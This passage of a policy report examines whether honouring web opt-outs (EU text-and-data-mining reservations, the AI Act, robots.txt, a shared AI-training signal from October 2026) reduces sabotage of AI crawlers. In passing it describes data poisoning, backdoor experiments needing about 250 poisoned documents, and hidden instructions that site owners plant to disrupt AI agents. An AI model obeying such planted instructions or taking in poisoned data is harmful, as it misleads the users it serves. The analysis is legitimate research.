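This is weak evidence against a motive effect, because GPC covers only part of what these groups want. A company can obey it fully and still collect data about a visitor, as long as it doesn't sell or share that data. In 2025, HTTP Archive still found Google Analytics on 53% of websites and Facebook's tracking tool on 16%. EFF wants companies to stop all tracking without consent, so it would have reason to keep Privacy Badger even if every business in California obeyed the law.

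The new duty on browsers gives researchers a chance to measure the effect. From January 2027, many more Californians will be able to refuse with one setting, so researchers could compare how the use of blockers changes there with how it changes in states that have no such law. This comparison will work only if browser makers limit the setting to California, and The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) suggests that they may give it to everyone. People in the other states could then send the same signal, but businesses there would have no duty to obey it. Researchers could then make a more useful comparison, between people whose refusals have legal force and people whose refusals do not.

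## The European right to reserve works from text and data mining

European copyright law gives refusals of AI training legal force by tying them to a right, much as California did for Global Privacy Control. Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) lets anyone copy works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has reserved that use. If the reservation is valid, an AI company needs the rightholder's permission to mine the work, and copying it without permission may infringe copyright.

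European courts have so far consistently treated AI training as a form of text and data mining, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, a two-part post on a legal blog.

The exception in Article 4 applies only if the company has lawful access to the work, so it doesn't cover someone who breaks through a paywall. It also doesn't apply if the rightholder has reserved the work "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for material that is publicly available online. Rightholders can't opt out of Article 3, a separate exception for scientific research organisations.

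The directive gives the right to refuse to the rightholder, so an illustrator who can't edit her host's robots.txt still has it, but she needs another way to express it. A reservation also refuses a use, whereas robots.txt refuses a visit. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which French publishers developed, lets a server add this line to its response:

```
tdm-reservation: 1
```

As with the shared training opt-out, a crawler whose operator obeys this line could still get stuck in a tarpit.

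### The duty on AI companies

Under copyright law alone, a rightholder whose reservation a company ignored has to sue. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also lets a public authority act even if she doesn't. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and obeying reservations under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025.

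A voluntary Code of Practice, published in its final version on 10 July 2025 (Open Future, 2026), describes how companies can meet this requirement. Under Measure 1.3, reproduced in slides from W3C (2025), signatories promise that their crawlers will obey robots.txt and that they will also respect other suitable machine-readable signals. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) explains that these other signals can come from standards organisations or from a process that the Commission runs with companies and rightholders.

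Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories in August 2025. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it did not take on the copyright commitments. Neither ByteDance nor Alibaba was on the first list.

The duty applies whether or not a company signs. The Commission's AI Office supervises every provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, and it gained enforcement powers in August 2026. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, hundreds of times what Tractor Supply paid for ignoring privacy signals in California. But the powers are only four months old, so companies have had little chance to learn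 how strictly the AI Office will use them.

GPTBot and ClaudeBot both obeyed robots.txt on the test sites that Liu and colleagues ran, but that experiment ended five months before the duty began, so it can't be evidence that the law made them comply. The companies may have been preparing for the duty, or they may have had other reasons. Repeating the experiment now would be more informative for Bytespider, which disobeyed then and whose owner might have more to lose today.

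In December 2025, four months after the duty took effect, OpenAI dropped its promise that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt. The company evidently didn't think the new rules prevented this. Its position makes sense if the duty covers copying for training but not visits made to answer a user's question. But it also means that the legal duty has so far done little for owners who object to fetchers.

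### Which refusals count as machine-readable

The directive doesn't name a technical format, and its wording is ambiguous. The phrase "such as" suggests that machine-readable means are only one example of an appropriate way to refuse. Recital 18, part of the directive's explanatory introduction, accepts only machine-readable means for online content, but it counts "terms and conditions of a website or a service" among them, even though most terms and conditions are ordinary prose.

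National courts have drawn different conclusions:

| Court | Case | Its view of a valid refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court, October 2024 | DPG Media v. HowardsHome | automated systems must be able to detect and process it |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, October 2025 | a dispute over a ban on scraping in a site's data policy | a publicly accessible web page can be enough |
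| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, December 2025 | Kneschke v. LAION | software must be able to interpret it and leave the work out automatically |

The Amsterdam case concerned a news-aggregation service that automatically reused publishers' feeds. According to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*, the judges treated Recital 18 as a binding instruction and required reservations of rights to take a technical form such as metadata or tags. Wolters Kluwer reads the Danish court's ruling as effectively treating anything publicly accessible online as machine-readable. Neither case was about AI training.

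The Hamburg case came closer. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION, the German non-profit that compiled LAION-5B, a table of picture addresses and captions used to train Stable Diffusion. While building the table, LAION had copied his photographs to check with an existing AI model whether each caption described its picture. The photographs were on a platform whose terms and conditions contained a reservation in plain language.

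A lower court had ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception. It added that Article 4 would probably not have helped LAION, because large language models can process ordinary prose, so the platform's terms could count as machine-readable. The higher court took the opposite view, using a test that Wolters Kluwer summarises as "machine-readable and actionable". A program must be able to work out what the text forbids and then skip the work without human help.

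The court applied this test to the technology available when LAION made the copies, in the second half of 2021. The refusal failed because software that could reliably understand a website's terms was not widely available then. The terms also did not mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to infer that the ban covered it.

A rightholder can therefore refuse clearly and still have no protection. Anyone reading the platform's terms would have understood that automated copying was unwelcome, but Kneschke lost because a program in 2021 would not have recognised the refusal. The same wording might be a valid reservation against copying in 2025, and Wolters Kluwer doubts that a court would decide an otherwise identical case from that year the same way. Rightholders usually don't know when a company copied their work, so they can't easily tell which standard applies.

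Even a perfect reservation would not have won Kneschke the case, because the court also accepted LAION's defence under the research exception. This matters especially for pictures, because a research organisation can lawfully compile a table of addresses that no artist can opt out of, and companies can then use the table to find pictures. A company that downloads the pictures makes its own copies, though, and needs the general exception for those. The reservation would count at that point, which is when Spawning's ai.txt was supposed to work. The judgment was open to a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

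The Hamburg test also matters for the site owners who write refusals as hidden instructions to AI systems. Under the 2021 standard, a sentence forbidding AI training would probably have failed as a reservation. It has a better chance now, because AI companies can hardly argue that software cannot understand English. They could still argue that running a language model over every website's terms is too expensive, or that sentences such as "no commercial reuse" are too vague to act on automatically.

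Signatories of the Code have promised to follow robots.txt, so it looks like the safest choice for an owner who can edit it. But its rules are addressed to particular crawlers, while an Article 4 reservation covers a use, text and data mining. If a publisher disallows GPTBot and ClaudeBot, and a new company's crawler then copies the whole site, the publisher would say it had obviously refused AI training. The company could answer that it found no rule for its own crawler and no general reservation. An asterisk rule, which applies to every crawler without a rule of its own, would prevent this dispute, but it would also turn away search engines that the publisher had not separately allowed.

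### The Commission's unfinished list

The Commission wants to settle the format by publishing a list of opt-out signals that signatories have to obey in addition to robots.txt. It consulted on the list until 23 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* reports that the Commission planned to reach agreement in workshops, publish the list and then review it at least every two years.

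The list doesn't seem to have appeared yet. The consultation evaluated seven protocols and found strong disagreement, according to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* by CEPIC, which represents picture agencies. CEPIC took part in the first workshop, on 2 June, according to its *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article from the technology industry's Disruptive Competition Project, reports that the Commission then delayed the second workshop because participants had disagreed at the first.

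That article criticises all seven protocols, especially TDMRep and one from the Creator Assertions Working Group. It calls TDMRep redundant and unworkable. The Working Group's protocol puts the refusal in the file itself, and the article objects that websites routinely strip such data, that anyone can alter it, and that it doesn't reliably show who owns a work. It also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops. The industry saves money if the list stays short, but the article's point about stripped data is sound, and Liu and colleagues made it too.

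Artists are worse off if signatories only have to follow robots.txt, because an artist who posts on somebody else's platform may then have no recognised way to use her legal right to reserve her work. On 19 October 2026, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still listed the lack of an agreed standard and a lack of respect for robots.txt among the main problems with Article 4. The organisation asked for a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs.

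Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* reports that a study for the Commission also favours a registry. The registry would use digital fingerprints, codes that software calculates from the content of a work. A picture keeps its fingerprint when somebody renames the file, converts it to another format or posts a nearly identical copy elsewhere. An AI company could calculate the fingerprint of each picture it downloads, look it up in the registry and discard the picture if the rightholder has refused.

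This would help with reposts, which robots.txt could not handle and Spawning's registry of addresses could handle only partly. It could also strengthen the avoidance effect. Nightshade's changes are small, so the treated copy might well match the original's fingerprint. If so, a company that honoured the registry would also discard the poisoned copy, wherever a fan had reposted it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the makers of Nightshade could try to change the fingerprint along with the picture.

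The proposed registry would not decide who owns a work, so people could presumably register pictures they don't own. Artists would also still have to register their works. The British government considered a similar registry in 2024 and has since shelved its opt-out plan. According to Pinsent Masons, respondents had told the government that individual creators and small businesses would find it impossible to opt out across many platforms and copies.

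### Robots.txt and personal data

Data protection law may give robots.txt legal force where copyright law does not. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation. The guidelines concern private companies that collect personal data from the web to train AI. The consultation closed on 30 October, and the EDPB has not yet published the final version.

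Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect only the personal data it needs. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says one step companies should take to comply is to exclude websites that "clearly oppose the scraping of their content" and signal this through measures such as robots.txt, ai.txt or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. The board also states that the lack of a robots.txt file doesn't amount to consent.

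Data protection law could help people whom Article 4 leaves out. A forum owner usually doesn't hold the copyright in her members' posts, so it is doubtful that she can reserve them. But the posts are full of personal data, and the EDPB wants companies to respect her robots.txt file for that reason. Companies that scrape without consent usually have to show that their interests outweigh those of the people concerned, which depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* notes that anti-scraping features such as robots.txt affect those expectations.

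Scraping companies object to giving robots.txt legal force. Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* argues that turning a rudimentary 30-year-old standard into a legal barrier will disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. Zyte has an obvious interest, but robots.txt is poorly suited to this purpose. It records what a site's owner wants, and the site's members may disagree. Some might be happy to have their posts in a training set, while others might object even if the site allows every crawler. The EDPB accepts that even people who know about scraping can do little to prevent their data from being collected.

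### Like Company v. Google

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has not yet ruled on whether Article 4 covers AI training. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v. Google* (C-250/25). Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, sued Google, alleging that Google had trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on Like Company's articles and had reproduced those articles in answers to users. A court in Budapest sent the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the answers.

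On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the Advocates General who propose rulings to the judges, advised the court not to answer the questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and he thought training fell outside the right the company relied on, which protects press publishers against online use of their articles. For completeness, he added that in his view Article 4 generally permits AI training.

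The judges don't have to follow this advice, and Szpunar warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. If the court agrees with him, companies will be allowed to train on lawfully accessible works by default, and a reservation will be the main way for rightholders to refuse under EU copyright law. A rightholder whose refusal fails for technical reasons, like the one in Hamburg, would then have none of the protection that the directive offers.

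Szpunar proposes a different test for chatbot answers. Google may infringe a publisher's right if Gemini gets an article by circumventing effective technical measures, such as a paywall. It may also infringe the right if an answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the user no longer needs the original. The right doesn't protect facts, so a publisher who had disallowed every fetcher might have no claim against a chatbot that read an open page and retold the news in its own words. That depends on whether robots.txt counts as an effective technical measure. It is much weaker than a paywall, because it doesn't stop a program that ignores it.

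The opinion does help publishers on one point. Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open have implicitly consented to their use. According to *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026), Szpunar disagreed, partly because Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher who blocks them may lose visibility in search results.

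Schrepel thinks this undermines Szpunar's claim elsewhere in the opinion that his approach leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position". A publisher that walks away from Google may lose the search engine that brings most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. Schrepel also counted 34 claims about the market in the opinion and found no source for 18.

His objection is strongest for routine news that dozens of sites report, and weaker for publishers with exclusive material, who are harder to replace. It also applies less to training, which a site can refuse through Google-Extended without leaving search. The Commission has sent publishers a questionnaire on Google's opt-out for AI search, with answers due on 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*).

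The dispute matters for people who want to be paid. If companies needed the reserved works, a reservation could push them to buy licences, as the Nightshade team hopes its tool will. If Schrepel is right about the balance of power, many publishers and artists will be able to refuse the use of their works but unable to sell licences, and Nightshade will still appeal to them.

### Proof and remedies

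The Like Company case shows how hard it is to prove a breach. The company had the means to sue, but the Advocate General still saw nothing to support its allegation about training. An illustrator with a portfolio site is in a much weaker position.

The AI Act gives an illustrator some information by requiring providers to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template, they should name their crawlers, state when they collected the data and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that scraped ten million domains would list one million, and the illustrator's portfolio would most likely be among the nine million left out. Even the owner of a listed site would learn only that the company had taken something from it. The Commission recommends that companies tell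 rightholders more on request, but this is voluntary.

The EDPB's draft would go further for personal data by making it good practice, though not a requirement, for companies to publish the addresses of scraped pages in a searchable form, with the dates of collection. An owner could then compare the dates with her robots.txt file to see whether companies had obeyed it. This change would be the most useful one for the third premise, that people can see when companies obey.

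A rightholder who proves a breach can ask a national court for damages or for an order against further copying. That may be less than she wants, because the model has already been trained on her work. The EDPB notes that a company can't easily delete personal data from a trained model, and the same is presumably true of a drawing style. Only the AI Office can enforce Article 53 against the company, and any fine goes to public funds, not to her.

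Reservations are also hard to enforce outside the EU. The AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, and under one of its recitals, they should respect reservations wherever they train. But copyright is territorial, and Szpunar devotes a separate part of his opinion to whether EU law can protect works against training outside the Union. A company that sells nothing in Europe faces little risk under either law. The operator of an anonymous script also faces little risk, because rightholders can't identify the person to sue.

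Legal force therefore makes a refusal more credible in a fairly narrow set of cases. It gives large companies that sell models in Europe a good reason to keep obeying robots.txt when they collect training data, even if that becomes expensive. Companies can drop a voluntary promise more easily, as Twitter did with Do Not Track. But a site owner sees almost none of this difference, because her server log looks the same whether OpenAI keeps GPTBot away voluntarily or to avoid a fine. Disguised crawlers also continue to visit her site.

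### Sabotage in Europe

Nobody seems to have compared sabotage in Europe with sabotage elsewhere, so there is no evidence that the right to refuse has reduced it. At least one European has the right and sabotages anyway. Gergely Nagy, who is Hungarian, built Iocaine more than three years after the June 2021 deadline for EU countries to introduce the exception and its opt-out. He can reserve his own writing from mining, but that would neither reduce the load on his server nor end his campaign against the people who run crawlers.

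One programmer's example is weak evidence, and he built Iocaine before the AI Office had any power to enforce reservations. A fairer test would repeat Khodayari and colleagues' search for hidden instructions after August 2026 and check whether such instructions had declined more on European sites than on American ones. The result would be hard to interpret if AI companies obeyed robots.txt equally well everywhere, because American site owners would then benefit from the European law too.

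## The shared AI training opt-out of October 2026

Neither the European Commission nor the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the formal robots.txt standard, has settled on a format for refusals. In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences to agree on how publishers could state which AI uses they accept. The group was still divided on 30 October 2026, when Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler signal that covers only training.

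### What the working group disagreed about

The group meant to finish by September 2025, but during that month's last call, the final round of objections before a document moves forward, several participants attacked the basic approach. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) singles out the objection that AI is "a technique, not a purpose". Search engines use AI throughout, and other software uses it to translate pages or make them accessible, so an owner who refused all AI could block uses she had not considered.

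At a meeting in Zürich, members tried naming purposes instead. A publisher could have refused to let its pages be used to train large general-purpose models or in AI-generated output, and still appeared in search results made up of links and verbatim excerpts. The IETF AIPREF Working Group's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated account of a March meeting, reports that this proposal also failed under scrutiny and that the group removed the terms for search and AI output from its drafts.

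Search was the hardest part. Some members worried that a search engine might refuse to list a site unless its owner consented to AI training. But search engines train models on the pages they index in order to rank them, so they can't easily obey a total ban on training. The group's August draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), proposed that an owner who allows search also allows a search engine to train models on her pages, as long as it uses those models only for search. The draft opened with a notice that its contents did not reflect consensus.

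The September version by Keller and Thomson has the same notice. It adds a category called "AI use", which roughly means feeding a page to a generative model to produce an answer. The category excludes material that the user provides directly, but members haven't decided whether giving the model a web address counts as providing the page. This question resembles the dispute over user-triggered fetchers.

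Members found it easier to agree on training, which the September draft defines as using material to "modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". A company could still train a spam filter on a page whose owner had refused, because a spam filter only sorts messages.

### How to read the new signal

Kevin Kelley, Anthropic's technical lead for standards, took the group's definition of training and wrote a ten-page draft around it. Rijo quotes his example:

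```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a use instead of a crawler, which it would normally name. Kessler (2026) explains in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* that the two underscores are there because some software matches crawler names loosely and might otherwise confuse the use with a crawler. The second line refuses training on every page of the site. The third makes an exception for the folder /press-kit/, and it overrides the second because robots.txt gives precedence to the longest matching path.

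Under the working group's own method, set out in the IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), an owner would refuse by adding a new kind of line to robots.txt, such as "Content-Usage: train-ai=n". Google's current software drops lines it doesn't recognise, according to Sasson, so Google would first have to update it to read the new one. Kelley's version uses only the kinds of line that crawlers can already read. In August 2026, Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* found the working group's signal in use only in demonstrations by the signal's authors.

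Under Kelley's draft, a robots.txt file that doesn't name the training signal expresses no preference about training, and the asterisk in "User-agent: *" never stands for that signal. No existing file named the signal when he published the draft. Owners whose file disallows the whole site for "User-agent: *" will probably assume, wrongly, that it already refuses training.

This is sensible because asterisk rules are about visits. An owner may have disallowed unknown crawlers just to save bandwidth, and another may have allowed every crawler so that people can find her site. If companies read the first file as a refusal of training, they would also have to read the second as consent.

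The exception matters when a company gets the page in some other way. Suppose a site owner disallows all crawlers with an asterisk but admits Microsoft's Bingbot by name so that her pages appear in Bing. Microsoft then has those pages, and under the new signal she hasn't refused training. A rule against GPTBot doesn't help her, because it applies only to OpenAI.

### What each company promised

None of the four companies had said by early November that it was obeying the signal yet.

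| Company | Start | What the signal will refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | training |
| Google | early 2027 | training of Gemini models, and use of the page in some Gemini answers |
| OpenAI | "in the coming months" | "foundational generative AI training" |
| Anthropic | no date, work has begun | training |

OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and says existing rules against its crawlers will continue to apply. Its phrase "foundational generative AI training" may be narrower than the draft, which covers any change to a generative model's parameters, including later fine-tuning. This could just be loose wording. OpenAI says it will publish details when it implements the signal. Anthropic's commitment comes from Kelley's message to the working group's mailing list.

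Google plans to apply the signal to more than training. According to a statement by John Mueller of Google Search, reproduced in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026), Google will treat the signal as if the owner had disallowed Google-Extended, unless her file mentions Google-Extended itself. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), Google-Extended covers both training and grounding, which means looking up web pages to base an answer on them, in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's service for developers. An owner who only wants to refuse training may therefore disappear from Gemini's sourced answers. She can return by expressly allowing Google-Extended, but this would apparently let Google train on her pages again.

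PPC Land reports that in June 2026, under regulatory pressure, Google began testing a separate setting for the AI summaries in its search results, and that it is now offering the setting to some site owners.

Microsoft lets site owners refuse training and grounding separately. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a third option that lets Microsoft's own AI products use a page but keeps it out of the grounding services Microsoft provides to others. None of these choices affects a site's ordinary Bing ranking.

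However, Microsoft's change may hurt owners who refused long ago. Since 2023 they have been able to limit Microsoft's AI uses of their pages with two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache. Microsoft will stop treating these tags as AI refusals on 1 March 2027. Grounding will then go back to the default, "allowed", for anyone who hasn't switched (Cornelißen, 2026, *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training*). From 15 December 2026, eligible owners can record a temporary grounding refusal, but it expires on 30 September 2027. An owner who misses the news could find Microsoft using pages it had previously agreed to leave alone, which is the kind of experience that creates a grievance.

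### The companies' case and their critics

The companies mainly argue that the signal is convenient, because an owner no longer has to look up each AI company's crawlers and add a rule whenever a new one appears. The signal also covers future companies that decide to read it, so a newcomer couldn't use the absence of its crawler's name from the file as an excuse. Google adds that publishers, civil society groups and regulators had asked for a signal like this, and that it is consistent with the EU's Code of Practice.

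In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026), who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, accepts that a single refusal would help owners but objects to how the companies presented it. Kelley's text is an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and people submit more than a thousand a year. The working group has adopted two other drafts on the same subject, but not Kelley's. Still, if the largest AI and search companies all read the signal and owners use it, it may become the standard in practice whatever the group decides.

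Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, makes the same complaint more sharply, calling the joint announcement "the antithesis" of the standards process (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). The complaint is fair, but waiting also has drawbacks. Companies defended ignoring users' Do Not Track requests by saying that nobody had agreed on a standard, and these four can hardly use that excuse now. They could still change their minds, and OpenAI writes that it will "adapt its practices" as the discussions continue.

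Cooper's more important criticism is that the signal doesn't deal with search. Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market, and they could have given owners a simple way to allow search but refuse training. She also thinks the industry has shifted its attention from training to inference, when a finished model produces answers. An owner who worries that chatbots will keep readers away from her site still has to find each company's own setting for that, although the shared signal was supposed to make this unnecessary.

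Springer also objects that the draft permits training unless an owner refuses. The draft actually treats silence as no preference, and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a company should assume in that case. But a company that finds no refusal will presumably train on the page, so Springer is right about the effect.

Abu-Fadel also cites figures from ScalePost, a firm that measures AI visibility. The four companies' crawlers made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. That percentage looks worse than it is, because it comes to about 1.5 million requests for the file, or up to 1,000 per property per day, and a crawler needs to check only once a day. The figures don't show whether the crawlers obeyed what they read.

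### What the promises leave out

Cornelißen points out that the signal doesn't apply to data that companies have already collected. An illustrator whose pictures a company used to train a model in 2023 gets nothing for it, and the company may keep training on its copies.

Companies also get pages from third parties. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents online publishers, calls the signal "window dressing" because the four companies haven't promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl. The signal doesn't keep crawlers out, so if an owner adds it and removes her rule against Common Crawl's CCBot, thinking she no longer needs it, the archive can copy her site again and pass it on to developers. A company could avoid training on copies of opted-out pages by checking the original site's robots.txt before using any page, whatever its source.

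Agents, user-triggered fetchers and the crawlers of companies that made no promise can visit as before. Meta hasn't committed to the signal, although a spokesman said the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences. ByteDance, whose crawler didn't follow robots.txt in earlier tests, isn't among the four companies that committed either.

Outsiders can't check whether the companies keep the promise, because a crawler's visit doesn't breach the new signal. OpenAI promises an update on its implementation but doesn't mention an outside audit. One section of the September draft by Keller and Thomson would require developers to pass on information about owners' preferences when they distribute a model, though members may still remove that section. The requirement would at least give outsiders a statement to examine, but a company that keeps its models on its own servers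 might not have to provide one.

### Would the signal reduce sabotage?

The signal lets a publisher refuse AI training everywhere and still allow search with a few lines of text, although Google will interpret the refusal somewhat more broadly. It doesn't help an owner who wants fewer crawler visits. Artists whose hosts control robots.txt still can't use the signal themselves, but their hosts could add it more easily than they could maintain a growing list of crawlers.

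We can't tell whether the companies will obey the opt-out until they start applying it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers obeyed robots.txt in earlier tests, which is modest evidence that those two companies will also keep their promise to honour the opt-out.

The signal's main weakness is that site owners can see crawlers visit but can't see how companies use what they collect. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* said that one line "could soon stop scraping", even though the same article explains that the signal governs use. An owner who believes the line stops scraping will add it, find GPTBot in her log and conclude that OpenAI has ignored her. The signal could therefore make such owners angrier even if every company obeyed it. They would do better to keep their existing rules against named crawlers as well, which Cornelißen recommends until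 all four companies read the signal.

The signal also affects which traps can harm only the companies that ignore it. Nightshade pictures on pages covered by the signal harm only companies that train on them despite the refusal. A tarpit owner who wants to spare companies that honour the signal still has to disallow the tarpit for their crawlers.

Any reduction in sabotage would therefore probably come from people whose complaint is about training and who believe the companies' assurances. Neither SourceHut, which was fighting server load, nor the founders of Poison Fountain would have much reason to act differently.

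### How researchers could measure the effect

Nobody seems to have published a count of sites using the signal. Researchers could start by checking how many sites that already have rules for AI crawlers add the signal.

The staggered start dates make a before-and-after comparison possible. In the simplest version, researchers would follow sites that already have traps, such as the hosts on which Khodayari and colleagues found hidden instructions, and record which ones remove them. They would compare sites that add the signal with similar sites that don't. They would also need a much larger sample of ordinary sites to catch new traps, because traps are rare. If one site in 1,000 had a trap, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 such sites, and a fall to 80 in a fresh sample could easily be due to chance.

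Owners who add the signal will follow AI news and care about training more than those who don't, so they may be more likely to set traps in the first place. Researchers could avoid this bias by recruiting owners willing to use the signal and helping a randomly chosen half add it at once, while the rest wait a year. They could also tell some of the first group what is known about the companies' compliance, to find out whether reassurance affects trap-setting.

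The counts should separate different kinds of sabotage. The signal covers training, so it should mainly affect poisoned text and pictures. Instructions meant to disrupt agents make a useful comparison because the signal doesn't restrict agents. If both fell by the same amount, the cause would more likely be something else, such as sabotage going out of fashion, although goodwill towards AI companies could also reduce both. Mazes are harder to count because some servers show them only to suspected crawlers, so researchers may have to ask the servers' owners.

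The "before" measurement should come from pages archived before 30 October 2026, because the announcement itself may have changed what people do. Common Crawl would be a reasonable source, although researchers would lose track of any site that starts to disallow its crawler, CCBot.

Several other changes could still mislead researchers. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Google is extending its separate opt-out for AI search, which might lead a publisher to take down a hidden instruction. Microsoft retires the old NoArchive and NoCache tags a month after it starts reading the new signal, so new grievances could hide a fall in old ones. Researchers could partly deal with this by separately analysing the sites that used those tags.

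They should also ask owners whether they think the companies are obeying the opt-out. If traps stayed up and most owners believed the companies were still training on their pages, the study would provide little evidence about how people respond when they know a company has respected their refusal. If owners believed the companies were obeying and kept their traps anyway, that would be much stronger evidence against a motive effect.

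## How the cases compare and what honouring refusals changes

Until someone runs such a study, the best evidence comes from comparing cases where people sabotaged AI systems or advertising networks, or could have refused instead.

| Case | Who sabotages | Main motive | Are obedient parties spared? | Refusal available | Honoured? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes, Iocaine | website owners | server load, hostility to AI | if robots.txt covers the trap | robots.txt | by most big companies' training crawlers in tests, not by disguised ones | SourceHut changed tools, Nagy kept his maze |
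| AI Labyrinth | Cloudflare's customers | unknown | yes, by design | robots.txt | as above | no figures |
| Nightshade | artists | consent, payment, jobs | only where a refusal covers the picture | often none, apart from Spawning's registry | apparently by Stability AI | about 250,000 downloads in five days |
| Poison Fountain | opponents of AI, some site owners | stopping AI | only where a site has a real robots.txt rule | robots.txt | as for Nepenthes | still running in August 2026 |
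| Hidden instructions | mostly site operators | disruption, data protection, spotting bots | only where the site also refuses visits | robots.txt | by some fetchers, not others | most pages already had theirs a year earlier |
| AdNauseam | web users | tracking without consent | yes, if a site posts EFF's policy | Do Not Track | rarely | Google removed it from its store |
| European reservations | no count | no survey | depends on the trap | yes, with legal force | partly | no comparison with other regions |
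| Shared training opt-out | no count yet | no survey yet | from poison, but not from tarpits | since 30 October 2026 | not yet in early November | too early to tell |

None of the saboteurs in the table clearly had a way to refuse that covered their whole complaint and that they could see companies generally obeying. Their persistence is therefore weak evidence that honouring refusals doesn't reduce sabotage.

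The table is also biased towards failure, because most of these cases attracted attention only after somebody built a trap. It omits forum owners who disallowed GPTBot, saw it stay away and did nothing more, and there may be many of them. To find out, researchers would have to start from sites that refuse and count how many also set traps.

### A simple model of the harm

A developer's expected harm from sabotage is the product of three numbers:

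```
expected harm = live traps × chance of taking one in × damage per trap
```

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 live traps on the web, 600 of them behind a robots.txt refusal. A developer's crawler ignores refusals and has a 10% chance of taking in any given trap. Each trap it takes in costs the developer $200. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.1 × $200, or $20,000.

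If the developer starts obeying robots.txt, its crawler no longer reaches the 600 traps behind refusals. The chance stays at 10% for the other 400, so the average chance falls from 10% to 4% and the expected harm falls to $8,000. This avoidance effect starts as soon as the crawler obeys robots.txt.

To add the motive effect, suppose people then take down 150 of the traps behind refusals, and later 50 of the others:

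| Situation | Developer that starts obeying | Rival that never obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| The developer obeys | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| 150 traps behind refusals come down | $8,000 | $17,000 |
| 50 other traps also come down | $7,000 | $16,000 |

When owners remove traps that the obedient developer's crawler already avoids, only that developer's rival benefits. The motive effect helps an obedient developer only if people also remove traps that no refusal covers, such as pictures altered with Nightshade on hosts that don't let artists refuse.

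The model counts the harm from each trap separately. This is reasonable for tarpits, because each one wastes a crawler's time regardless of the others. It is less suitable for poison that works only in quantity. In the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded, so removing a few documents could prevent all of the damage or none of it, depending on how many remain.

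### How common is grievance, and who notices obedience?

The number of traps will fall only if many saboteurs have a grievance that honouring refusals would address, and if they notice that companies have started honouring them. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) write in *Consent in Crisis* that crawlers that respect robots.txt "disincentivize adversarial tactics" meant to impede them. They mention this motive effect in passing and don't test it.

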